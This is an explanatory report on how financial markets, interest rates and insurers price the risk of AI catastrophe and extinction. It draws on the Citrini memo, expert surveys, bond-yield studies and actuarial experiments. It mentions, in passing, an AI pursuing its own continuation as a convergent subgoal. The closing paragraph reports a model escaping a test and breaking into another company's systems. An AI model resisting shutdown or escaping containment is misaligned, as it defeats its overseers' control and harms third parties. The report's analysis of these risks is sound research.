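If 90% of false warnings about new technology sound like fiction and 45% of true ones do, then sounding like fiction halves the odds that a warning is true. Hubinger's 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would become 1 to 18, or about 5%. Reaching Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would mean dividing the odds by about 1,100, so at most one true warning in 1,100 could have sounded like fiction. At that rate, 2,200 true warnings would include at most about two that did, and atomic bombs and hijacked airliners are already two. A rate that low is hard to believe. Sounding like fiction justifies a modest reduction, and only for people whose estimate does not already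 allow for how far-fetched the scenario sounds.

### A fictional crisis that investors took seriously

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, a small firm called Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a piece of fiction about AI written as a memo from June 2028, and Wall Street paid close attention. The preface, which OODA Loop reproduced under the same title, called it "a scenario, not a prediction" and denied that it was "AI doomer fan-fiction".

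The memo describes a severe but entirely economic disaster in which nobody dies. AI agents do white-collar work so cheaply that companies lay off many people. Profits rise and spending falls, and companies respond to the weaker sales by cutting more jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, gives the outcome as unemployment of 10.2% and a 38% fall in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Software companies default on their loans, and people with excellent credit can no longer afford their mortgages.

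On the Monday, shares in the companies named in the memo fell sharply. American Express lost 7.2%, the delivery company DoorDash 6.6% and the private equity firm KKR 8.9%, according to CNN figures quoted in the Observational Epidemiology blog post *Traders who have ignored threats to Fed independence* (2026). A fund of software companies lost 4.8%, according to The Edge Singapore, while the index fell by only 1%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

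Other news that day makes the memo's effect hard to measure. President Trump had just announced that he would raise tariffs to 15%, and the Associated Press market report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), attributed the fall to tariffs and general fears about AI without mentioning the memo. IBM lost 13%, its worst day since 2000, after Anthropic said its coding tool could modernize the old programs that run on IBM machines. The investment firm Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals the week before, which *Stock Market Update* connects to the fall in KKR. The index also opened roughly flat on Monday morning (Sosnick, 2026, *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*), although the memo had been public since Sunday. The index had dropped 1.6% over the same kind of worry on February 12, ten days before the memo came out (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*).

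A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much investors believed the memo. In its scenario, the S&P 500 falls 38% from close to 8,000 in October 2026, which would leave it near 4,960, about 28% below its level on the Friday before publication. If the memo caused the whole 1% drop, investors raised the probability of the scenario by less than four percentage points. The named companies fell about six points more than the market, so the same reasoning would allow a larger increase for them. If investors expected American Express to lose half its value in such a crisis, a six-point fall would match a 12-point increase in probability, again assuming nothing else moved the price.

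The economist Paul Krugman stressed that the memo contained no new facts. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he compared it with the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion that frightened some American listeners. He thought investors reacted because tariffs and the risk of war had already made them nervous. Some of them may have sold without believing any of the memo, only because they expected others to sell.

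Professionals responded to the memo very differently from how they usually respond to extinction scenarios. Krugman argued that AI would lower prices and leave other people with more to spend, so total demand need not fall. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal based on current economic data, according to Fortune (2026). Oninvest's *Feelings are not pleasant* reports that Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, praised the memo. *The blog post that rattled Wall Street* (2026) told human resources chiefs that even a "flawed fiction" deserved attention if it moved markets.

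The University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center also asked finance experts whether an AI productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the value of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 10% agreed, 29% disagreed and 61% were uncertain, according to the center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. One of the experts, Anil Kashyap, objected that the memo had large organizations reacting far faster than they could in real life. Labeling a scenario science fiction usually prevents this kind of criticism of a specific step.

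Professional risk-takers evidently do not reject a scenario just because it is fiction. The memo named companies, fees and a date about two years away, so analysts could check it in a spreadsheet and traders could act on it the same day. An extinction scenario has none of these features. Its harms are also less familiar to Wall Street than those of a recession, so a single episode can't show whether the link to earnings was what mattered. One way to separate the two explanations would be to test a fictional memo that names companies and estimates their losses in a survivable AI disaster, such as a month without electricity.

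### What AI experts know about the arguments

If people dismiss the danger because they know only the film version, those who know the arguments should be more worried. To test this, Field asked AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of a system with almost any goal to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Unlike the film version, this idea requires neither hatred of humans nor consciousness. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

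Experts who knew AI safety ideas better were slightly more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Some of the percentages show a larger gap. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the first group had only about 25 people, so the 15% represents roughly four of them.

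Several respondents seemed to be rejecting a movie version of AI risk. One said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another complained that a reading contained no evidence, only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field suspects that cartoonish public versions of the danger keep experts from learning about the technical ones.

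The survey can't show whether knowing the vocabulary of AI safety makes people more worried. Of the 111 respondents, 73 were academics, 18 worked in industry and 10 were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the survey. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because of their job, and many presumably chose the job because they were already worried, so some of the correlation may reflect who becomes a safety researcher. The survey also didn't recruit anyone as an investor or insurer, and the correlation may not hold for those groups.

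The survey also included an experiment, which is better evidence about cause. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts. One was a calm explanation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, titled *Myths and Moonshine* in an echo of Rutherford's remark. Another was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a third was a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the vivid text did no better than the others. Only 87 people got that far, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test. Still, the result is some evidence that neither a clearer argument nor a more frightening story would quickly change an expert's mind.

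## Losses that investors cannot collect on

An investor can accept the argument for extinction risk and still have no financial reason to change their holdings. If AI kills everyone, no one will be alive to receive a payout, so no investment can protect against it. This reasoning does not apply to a catastrophe that most people survive.

### Why extinction drops out of the portfolio

Suppose an investor puts the chance of extinction at *p* and has to split their money between AI shares and government bonds. *W* is their wealth if humanity survives, which depends on the split, and *u*(*W*) is how much they value that wealth. They also assign a value *D* to extinction, which may be enormously negative. Then:

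expected utility = (1 − *p*) × (average of *u*(*W*) if humanity survives) + *p* × *D*

The last term is the same for every split, because extinction is equally bad whatever the investor owned. The factor (1 − *p*) shrinks the rest of the score by the same proportion for every split, so the split that is best when *p* is zero is still best when *p* is 10%.

For example, suppose that if humanity survives, AI shares are equally likely to gain 60% or lose 40%, and bonds keep their value. An investor who follows the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the average logarithm of wealth, would put 42% of their money in AI shares. They would do the same if they thought extinction had a 50% chance, because extinction sets the return on both stocks and bonds to −100%, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

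The result assumes that the investor's trades don't change the chance of extinction, which is realistic for almost everyone. It also assumes that believing in extinction risk doesn't change what the investor expects if humanity survives. This is less realistic, because someone who thinks AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone probably also thinks it could become very profitable. An investor who becomes more worried about extinction could therefore consistently buy more AI shares. For example, if the belief raised their estimate of the chance of the 60% gain, assuming survival, from 50% to 60%, they would put 83% of their money in AI shares.

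### Catastrophes with survivors

Now suppose the investor sees no chance of extinction but a 10% chance of an AI disaster in which AI shares lose 80% and bonds keep their value. The other 90% of the time, shares gain 60% or lose 40% as before. The best stake in AI shares falls from 42% to about 3%. The disaster is as likely as extinction was in Hubinger's forecast, but the investor survives it, so they bear the loss and can spend what their bonds are worth. They could also buy put options, contracts that pay out when shares fall below a set price.

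Paul Tudor Jones called markets irrelevant to the danger he described, but in his scenario half of humanity survives. The survivors would still own assets, and some of those would hold their value better than others. Jones may still have been right in practice if the disaster was bad enough to close stock exchanges and bankrupt the sellers of put options. A hedge depends on courts, banks and a government that can pay its debts, so for a portfolio manager a disaster that destroyed those institutions would be much like extinction, while a month-long power cut would not.

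### Saving less

Extinction risk should change how much people save, even if it doesn't change which assets they buy. Someone who saves one more dollar for a year at a real (after-inflation) interest rate *r* gives up a dollar of spending now and gets 1 + *r* dollars next year, provided they are alive. They may also be impatient, and so value next year's spending less at a rate of *ρ* (time preference). If they expect their spending to grow by *g*, an extra dollar will matter less to them next year, by an amount that depends on their risk aversion, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, someone with twice as much to spend values an extra dollar half as much.

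If *δ* is the chance of extinction during the year, people will save up to the point where:

1 = (1 + *r*) × (1 − *δ*) ÷ [(1 + *ρ*) × (1 + *g*)^*γ*]

When the numbers are small, multiplying these factors is nearly the same as adding the percentages, which gives:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

Chow and colleagues use 1% for time preference, 1 for risk aversion and 1% for growth, which gives a real interest rate of 2%. An annual extinction probability of 1% raises the rate to 3%, because lenders want compensation for the 1% chance each year that they will die before they can spend the repayment. A dollar due in 30 years is worth 55 cents today at 2% and 41 cents at 3%.

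One worried person cannot change the interest rate, but they can spend more. With a risk aversion of 1, someone who lives entirely off their wealth should spend about a fraction *ρ* + *δ* of it each year. The 1% chance of extinction would double their annual spending from 1% to 2% of their wealth.

People seem to save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite studies in Malawi, where families saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, and after researchers corrected overly pessimistic beliefs about life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence on shared dangers is thinner. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, national saving tended to be lower where people thought nuclear war more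 likely, but the countries differed in many other ways that could explain the pattern.

Belief in extinction should change only one financial decision, how much to save, and a fund manager's clients make that decision themselves. A manager who took Hubinger seriously might retire early or stop paying into a pension, but neither would come up in a meeting with an S&P analyst.

### Interest rates as evidence of belief

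If many people feared extinction within a few decades, they would try to save less, and long-term real interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online essay in January 2023. They noted that people who expect to be very rich also have little reason to save, so the hopeful forecast would raise rates too. In their benchmark, AI that raised growth to 30% a year would raise the real interest rate to 31%. The 30- to 50-year real rates were low at the time, so either markets expected transformative AI to be a long way off or they were badly wrong.

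Interest rates are a better guide than share prices to what investors believe about AI. Extinction risk lowers the value of shares and the prospect of AI profits raises it, so the two effects can cancel out. Faster growth also raises the interest rate investors use to discount those profits, and the company that profits most may not be publicly traded.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using forecasts from dozens of countries and inflation-protected bonds. On average, when long-term growth forecasts rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point. But changes in expected growth never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in rates. They had no similar data on fear of extinction, so that part of the argument relies on theory and the studies of mortality.

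The formula also implies that a belief in extinction would raise interest rates much less than a belief in explosive growth would. The table uses the annual equivalents of forecasts from earlier in the report and assumes risk aversion of 1.

| Belief | Addition to the real interest rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Growth of 30% a year instead of 1% | 29 |
| Hubinger: 10% chance of extinction within a decade | 1.05 |
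| Concerned experts: 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.29 |
| Tournament domain experts: 3% chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.04 |
| Tournament superforecasters: 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.005 |

Hubinger's 10% would add about the same amount to a ten-year interest rate whether the danger was constant or doubled every year, because a lender repaid after ten years cares only about the chance of surviving that long. This makes the ten-year rate a better test of his forecast than a measure of what investors expect next year. But long-term rates often move by more than one point for ordinary reasons. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin estimated that they had risen by three to four points since the depths of the pandemic, and thought the main cause was probably central banks' fight against inflation.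 He said the rates ruled out explosive growth soon, but that even growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in them. A belief in extinction at Hubinger's odds would be even harder to detect, and the tournament experts' view would be undetectable.

Real interest rates are also no longer low. Halperin, speaking in March 2026, put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. By late September it was about 2.95% (Kotok, 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). The ten-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By December 2, 2026, it was 2.91% (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*). That rise of 1.3 points is slightly more than the formula would predict if investors had gone from ignoring extinction risk to accepting Hubinger's forecast.

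However, the rise in yields has more likely causes. Halperin mentioned AI companies' heavy borrowing, including a Meta bond of about $27 billion. The timing does not fit either. Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February was in real rates. Thirty-year yields also began climbing then, more than six months before Coxon and Hubinger spoke out. They peaked on October 5 and had fallen by 0.37 percentage points by November 23, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

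Several economists doubt that transformative AI would raise interest rates at all. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. Chow and colleagues concede a related exception, that if growth consists of new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar will stay valuable and people will keep saving. They concede another if people care only about how much they have compared with others. Both exceptions concern growth, so neither weakens the link between extinction and interest rates.

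The economist Caleb Maresca has built models in which AI moves interest rates in opposite directions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that the richest households will control the most AI labor, so everyone tries to build up wealth beforehand. Lenders then demand much higher returns, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. In his later model, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. These results make it hard to infer much about growth expectations from interest rates alone.

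For extinction, a more serious problem is that fear of a survivable disaster lowers interest rates, because people want safe savings to live on afterwards. Suppose people see a 1% annual chance of extinction and a 1% annual chance of an AI disaster that halves everyone's spending. With a risk aversion of 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much after the disaster, and the two effects on interest rates cancel. The real rate stays at 2%, the same as if nobody feared AI. With a risk aversion of 2, the disaster has the larger effect, and the rate is about 1%, compared with 3% if nobody feared AI. Interest rates could therefore be low even if investors were terrified of AI.

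The argument also depends on traders correcting the market if it is wrong. A trader who expects extinction could borrow long-term or bet against long-term bonds. But the bet pays only if other people become afraid and push interest rates up before the extinction. If they don't, the trader pays to hold the position every year and never profits from being right.

### Bond prices after new AI models

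Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) avoided some of these difficulties by studying how bond yields, the returns investors get at current prices, changed around AI news. The July 2026 version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They expected government bond yields to move if investors thought AI might transform the economy or end it, even though those bonds have no direct connection to AI companies.

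Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The decline seemed to start before a release, perhaps because outside testers had early access to some models, and it lasted for the roughly six weeks that Andrews and Farboodi tracked afterward.

Many other things moved the bond market in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how likely chance was to produce the result. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured the change in yields around each set. Within 15 trading days of a release, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested, a change as large as the real one had about a 4% probability of arising by chance. Within 30 days, the probability was 13%, too high to rule out luck. A second test, which kept the real release dates and shifted the bond data in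 time, gave 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one.

They then separated good news about AI progress from bad news. On Metaculus, the expected arrival date of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 good-news releases. The probability of a fall that large occurring by chance was less than 1% over the shorter period and 4% over the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the 13 bad-news releases. Removing any single release made little difference, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The good-news result lost statistical significance when they removed certain combinations of two or three dates.

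To find what beliefs could explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi used a more detailed version of the formula above, with a risk aversion of 2. In their model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or did some of each. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by risk aversion. An "extreme outcome" means either extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. Bonds would be worthless to their owners in both cases, so bond prices cannot show which one investors expect.

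Over all 30 releases, these changes add up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected growth or 2.93 points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome. The second total is hard to believe. Unless the probability rose between releases, it must have started at 2.93% or more, or at least a 26% chance per decade, and investors are unlikely to have thought it was that high in November 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find the totals surprisingly large, and describe their model's assumptions as implausible.

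The same data also contain a test of whether extinction risk alone explains the price movements around the releases. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that pay out on the same day are both worthless after extinction. A change in the probability of extinction should therefore not affect the ratio of their prices, for the same reason that it doesn't affect the investor's portfolio. For bonds lasting nine years or more, the ratio did move around the releases, so something else must have changed as well.

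Several rival explanations fit falling yields better. In Maresca's later model, AI enriches shareholders, while people who hold safe bonds save more because they expect to become poorer. The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes wealthy households richer, and that they save much of the gain. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that AI-driven growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. One piece of evidence against their explanation is that the cost of insuring against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases. PIMCO, a large bond manager, also thinks AI may increase demand for safe assets and lower interest rates, at least for several years.

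None of these accounts explains why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that these releases were not really bad news. Metaculus forecasters still raised their probability of human-level AI by 2040 by an average of half a percentage point around them, compared with 1.3 points around the good-news releases.

A different sample of models weakens the result. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Yield changes also did not differ meaningfully between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. If investors were reacting to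 AI progress in general, open and closed models should have moved yields in the same direction. Investors may instead be reacting to who will profit from AI, or the release dates may coincide with other news.

The same research has led to opposite conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which discussed an earlier version covering 15 releases, answered its title question with "No", emphasizing that yields moved in the wrong direction for a boom or an apocalypse. The 2026 version concludes that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, emphasizing that yields moved at all. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Farboodi said the earlier results suggested that "the market identifies some risk". She mentioned job losses and inequality as possibilities but had no specific evidence for them.

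The study measures changes in belief, so it can't show whether investors put the chance of extinction at zero or at 5%. It is some evidence against the idea that each impressive new model made investors more afraid of dying, since that fear by itself would have raised yields. Fear of a survivable harm, such as mass unemployment, would have lowered them, which also fits the reaction to the Citrini memo.

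### AI shares as insurance against AI

Someone who fears losing their income to AI has a reason to buy AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) builds a model of share prices on this idea. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and a set of tests, from which AI agents produced most of the paper.

In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. The leap raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, leaving the investor 25% poorer. It also more than triples the dividends of AI companies. AI shares therefore pay most when the investor most needs the money, like fire insurance, so investors bid up their price in advance. The insurance is only partial, because founders and early backers own much of the AI industry and the public can't buy their stakes.

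With a 1% annual chance of such a leap, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If a fifth of the leaps cause human extinction, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0. AI shares lose more mainly because Chen keeps the total chance of a leap at 1%, so making some leaps fatal leaves fewer survivable ones, the only ones in which AI shares pay off. Their larger fall is therefore consistent with the result that extinction doesn't affect the choice of portfolio.

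The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed odds. At a 0.1% annual chance, AI shares are only about 6% more expensive relative to their dividends than other shares. AI companies may also be expensive because investors expect them to earn a lot, and the model does not separate the two reasons. Chen lists flaws in the AI's work, including an incorrect proposition about when households would want to block AI development, but that error does not affect these prices.

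The model is still a reason not to treat high AI share prices as proof that investors are relaxed about AI. An office worker who buys Nvidia shares in case AI takes their job looks the same in the data as an enthusiast. Analysts who expect warnings of danger to increase AI companies' revenue would also recommend buying the shares.

### Private gains and shared harm

The owners and managers of AI companies can influence how dangerous AI becomes, but the law limits their losses if it causes harm. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only the money they put in. If a company causes more harm than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and its victims bear the rest.

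Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a project that would earn $50 billion if it goes well but has a 10% chance of causing a survivable disaster with $1 trillion of harm. For society, the project has an expected loss of $55 billion (90% of $50 billion, minus 10% of $1 trillion). Shareholders can lose only their $100 billion, so for them it has an expected gain of $35 billion. They would profit on average unless the chance of disaster was above one in three, while society would lose on average at anything above about 5%. If the possible harm rose to $10 trillion, the shareholders' calculation would not change.

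Other pressures make companies more careful than this. Banks charge more to lend to a company that might go bankrupt, and executives who cause a disaster lose their jobs and may face prosecution. These pressures are strongest when the possible harm is about the size of the company, and they grow very little beyond that. Insurers also limit their share of large losses by setting a maximum payout in each policy.

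Limited liability does not protect shareholders from extinction, since they would die too. But the gains from taking the risk go to a few people, while everyone shares the harm. A founder who accepts a 1% chance of human extinction in return for an immense fortune also accepts 80 million expected deaths among other people.

*The Economics of p(doom)* compares outcomes from the perspective of a planner who cares about everyone. Such a planner would spend heavily to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to build transformative AI if the danger could not be eliminated. That preference reverses only if people's enjoyment of extra wealth has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a great deal for safety. Competing companies, however, each have an incentive to hand more decisions to AI because that is faster and cheaper, and a company that keeps people in charge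 may lose its market to one that does not. A chief executive can believe the danger is real, regret it and carry on, because slowing down alone would cost the company a lot and reduce the danger only slightly.

A large pension fund may have a better reason to object than the AI company's other shareholders. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, including the AI developer in the example. If the disaster happens, the developer's $100 billion goes to the victims, and $900 billion of harm remains. If half of that falls on other listed companies, the fund loses $27.5 billion, whereas it gains $2.5 billion if the project goes well. At a 10% chance of disaster, the fund loses $500 million on average, so its manager should vote against a project that shareholders who own only the AI company would support.

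## How insurers treat AI losses they cannot price

When an AI company causes more harm than it can pay for, its victims depend on whatever insurance they or the company have bought. Insurers who don't know the odds of a loss usually charge more, limit what they will pay, or refuse to cover it. They are not rounding a small probability down to zero, because an insurer who thought a loss could never happen would cover it at no extra charge. Insurance can pay only if someone survives to file a claim, so no policy can cover human extinction.

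### What unknown odds do to a premium

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, wrote to 1,165 actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, and 42% sent usable replies. Each actuary advised an imaginary computer maker on the price of a warranty for a part that cost $100 to repair. Some read that experts agreed on the chance of failure, while others read the same figure as a best estimate on which experts disagreed. In some versions the computers could fail independently, and in others a manufacturing flaw would make either all of them fail or none.

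When computers failed independently, the expected loss averaged 85% of the price actuaries quoted if the experts agreed and 56% if they disagreed, so actuaries charged much more for the same expected loss when experts disagreed. When the computers shared a flaw, the expected loss averaged 60% of the price if the experts agreed and 36% if they disagreed. Of these cases, a shared flaw with disputed odds is the most like a fault in a widely used AI model, and actuaries charged the most for it.

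Actuaries in Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros's *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993) charged far more to insure against a flaw shared by many computers when experts disagreed about the odds. In theory, the disagreement shouldn't matter. If one expert puts the chance at 10% and an equally credible one puts it at 30%, the chance that every computer fails is 20%, just as if both had said 20%. For a flaw shared by 100,000 computers, with a best estimate of 1%, a dollar of premium at the median price bought $82 of cover when the experts agreed and $9 when they did not. The second price would be fair if the chance of failure were 11%. No more than 22 actuaries priced each version, so these figures are rough.

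The actuaries also added proportionally more to the price of unlikely losses. The expected loss averaged 72% of the price when the chance of failure was 10%, and 49% when it was 0.1%. An actuary who followed the threshold heuristic would have charged almost nothing for the rarest failures. Six actuaries refused to insure at all. All six had read that the experts disagreed, and five faced a shared flaw.

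Underwriters, who decide whether to accept a customer and at what price, reacted similarly. Kunreuther and colleagues asked 32 of them about an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of a $1 million leak, an expected loss of $10,000. Their average answers imply a premium of $17,500 when the odds and the size of the loss were both known, $27,000 when experts disagreed about the odds, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too.

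In interviews, underwriters at reinsurers said they would probably charge more to cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed. But they tended to decline at any price if they might be missing information that could make a difference, or if they could not judge how good their information was. AI involves both the kind of uncertainty they would charge more for and the kind that leads them to decline. Forecasters disagree about the odds of catastrophe, and even METR, using a developer's internal report, found the evidence too weak to rule out misalignment, while insurers normally see far less than METR did.

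Insurers have sensible reasons for this caution. When several bid for the same customer, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk tends to win, and that estimate is probably too low. Managers may also lose their jobs if the insurer fails, but gain only a share of the profits if it does well. All these prices were answers to hypothetical questions. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?*, a later American experiment on floods, hurricanes and house fires, also found that insurers charge more when the odds are ambiguous.

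### Berliner's nine tests

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine tests for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an international think tank for the insurance industry, applied his tests to generative AI. In the table, "fails" marks the three problems the association thought stood out.

| Test | What insurers need | How generative AI does |
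|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Hard to judge, because few users check their systems systematically |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can afford the worst case | Fails: faulty code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | A typical claim is affordable and predictable | Fails: damage to finances and reputation can be very large |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses happen to estimate the odds | Little data so far, but probably enough in a few years |
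| Information | Insurers can see how risky a customer is | Fails: insurers struggle to check how customers use AI |
| Premiums | The price covers the losses and customers can afford it | Uncertainty may make cover too expensive for small firms |
| Coverage limits | The maximum payout is acceptable to both sides | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make cover unacceptable |
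| Legality | The law makes clear what insurers can cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

None of these tests depends on whether a loss is likely enough to matter. A busy manager would forget a hazard because it is rare, but an insurer has a reason to refuse it, because insurers learn the odds from past claims and rare losses leave few of them.

The information test matters because customers know more than the insurer about how they use AI. Companies with the most dangerous systems have the most reason to buy cover, and an insured company has less reason to be careful. In the Geneva Association's survey of businesses, those that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance. A premium based on the average business would therefore be too low for the businesses most likely to buy.

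The Geneva Association describes its scoring as subjective. It scored everyday business uses, and an AI disaster that most people survived would probably score worse on maximum loss and frequency. Older AI systems, which perform narrow tasks such as classifying data, score better on most of the criteria.

### A cap that needs no probability

Insurers can limit their losses without knowing the odds. The reinsurer Gen Re describes a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, which cover losses from events such as ransomware attacks. Each customer pays $15,000 a year, for a total of $150 million, and can claim up to $2 million. About 2% of customers have an ordinary incident each year, which costs $250,000 on average. These 200 claims cost the insurer $50 million, and it can use its own records to set its price.

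Now suppose that 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and that someone tampers with the underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden way in for attackers. Nothing like this appears in any insurer's records, so the expected loss is unknown. The largest possible loss is easy to calculate:

largest loss = customers affected × maximum payout to each

This gives 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion, which is more than 50 years of premiums. Gen Re's solution is a sub-limit, a clause that sets a lower maximum for one kind of loss. If the policy pays no more than $100,000 for a loss that comes from a shared software supplier, the largest loss falls to 4,000 × $100,000, or $400 million. This calculation uses only the number of customers and the payout limit in the contract, so the result is the same whether the chance of the attack is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million.

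A price, by contrast, depends on the probability. If the chance of the attack were 1 in 100 a year, a fair charge for full cover would be $20,000 per customer using the assistant, more than the whole premium. At 1 in 10,000, it would be $200.

A loss of $400 million is still 267% of a year's premiums. Gen Re chose the sub-limit with reinsurance in mind. Under many cyber reinsurance contracts, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of premiums and losses only until losses reach about 300% of premiums. Ordinary claims in the example add another 33%, bringing the total to almost exactly 300%.

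The European capital rule for insurers does not account for how bad the worst 0.5% of years would be. Gen Re's method instead fixes the worst loss, regardless of how likely it is. An insurer that uses this method has accepted that the disaster could happen.

The sub-limit does not reduce the damage. If every affected customer lost $2 million, the insurer would pay 5% of the total and the customers would bear the other $7.6 billion. The calculation also depends on knowing which customers share a supplier. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warning that customers with different providers can still suffer AI losses together. As a fallback, Gen Re assumes that one event hits all 10,000 customers, which gives a maximum payout of $1 billion.

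Courts may also read the wording differently from the insurer. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion because its policies excluded acts of war. An appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, now requires its standalone cyber policies to exclude government-backed attacks and to set out how to decide whether a government was responsible.

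### Silent cover

Most policies that could pay for AI losses neither explicitly include nor exclude them, so they have no AI sub-limit to protect the insurer. Insurers call this silent cover.

Suppose an accounting firm bought insurance against professional mistakes in 2021 and has renewed it every year with the same wording. By 2026 its staff prepare tax returns with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The insurer may now have to pay for the agents' errors, but it has not asked about the agents or changed the price. Thousands of its other customers may also be using agents that run on the same AI model.

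*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports the same group's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies. The group's lead organization, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance, so it benefits if insurers and customers worry about this exposure. Independent evidence also suggests that insurers know little about their exposure. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants and concluded that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI".

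Insurers come closest to treating the odds of an AI disaster as zero when they provide silent cover, because they charge nothing for it. This is rarely because they have judged the odds to be negligible. Most of the policy wording is older than the technology, and nobody has gone back to check it. Subjects who never asked for probabilities in the experiment by Huber and colleagues likewise ignored a risk without judging it to be small.

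Customers can also be wrong about silent cover. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large businesses in the Geneva Association's survey thought their policies already covered generative AI. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review of the incident advised companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the term covers only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

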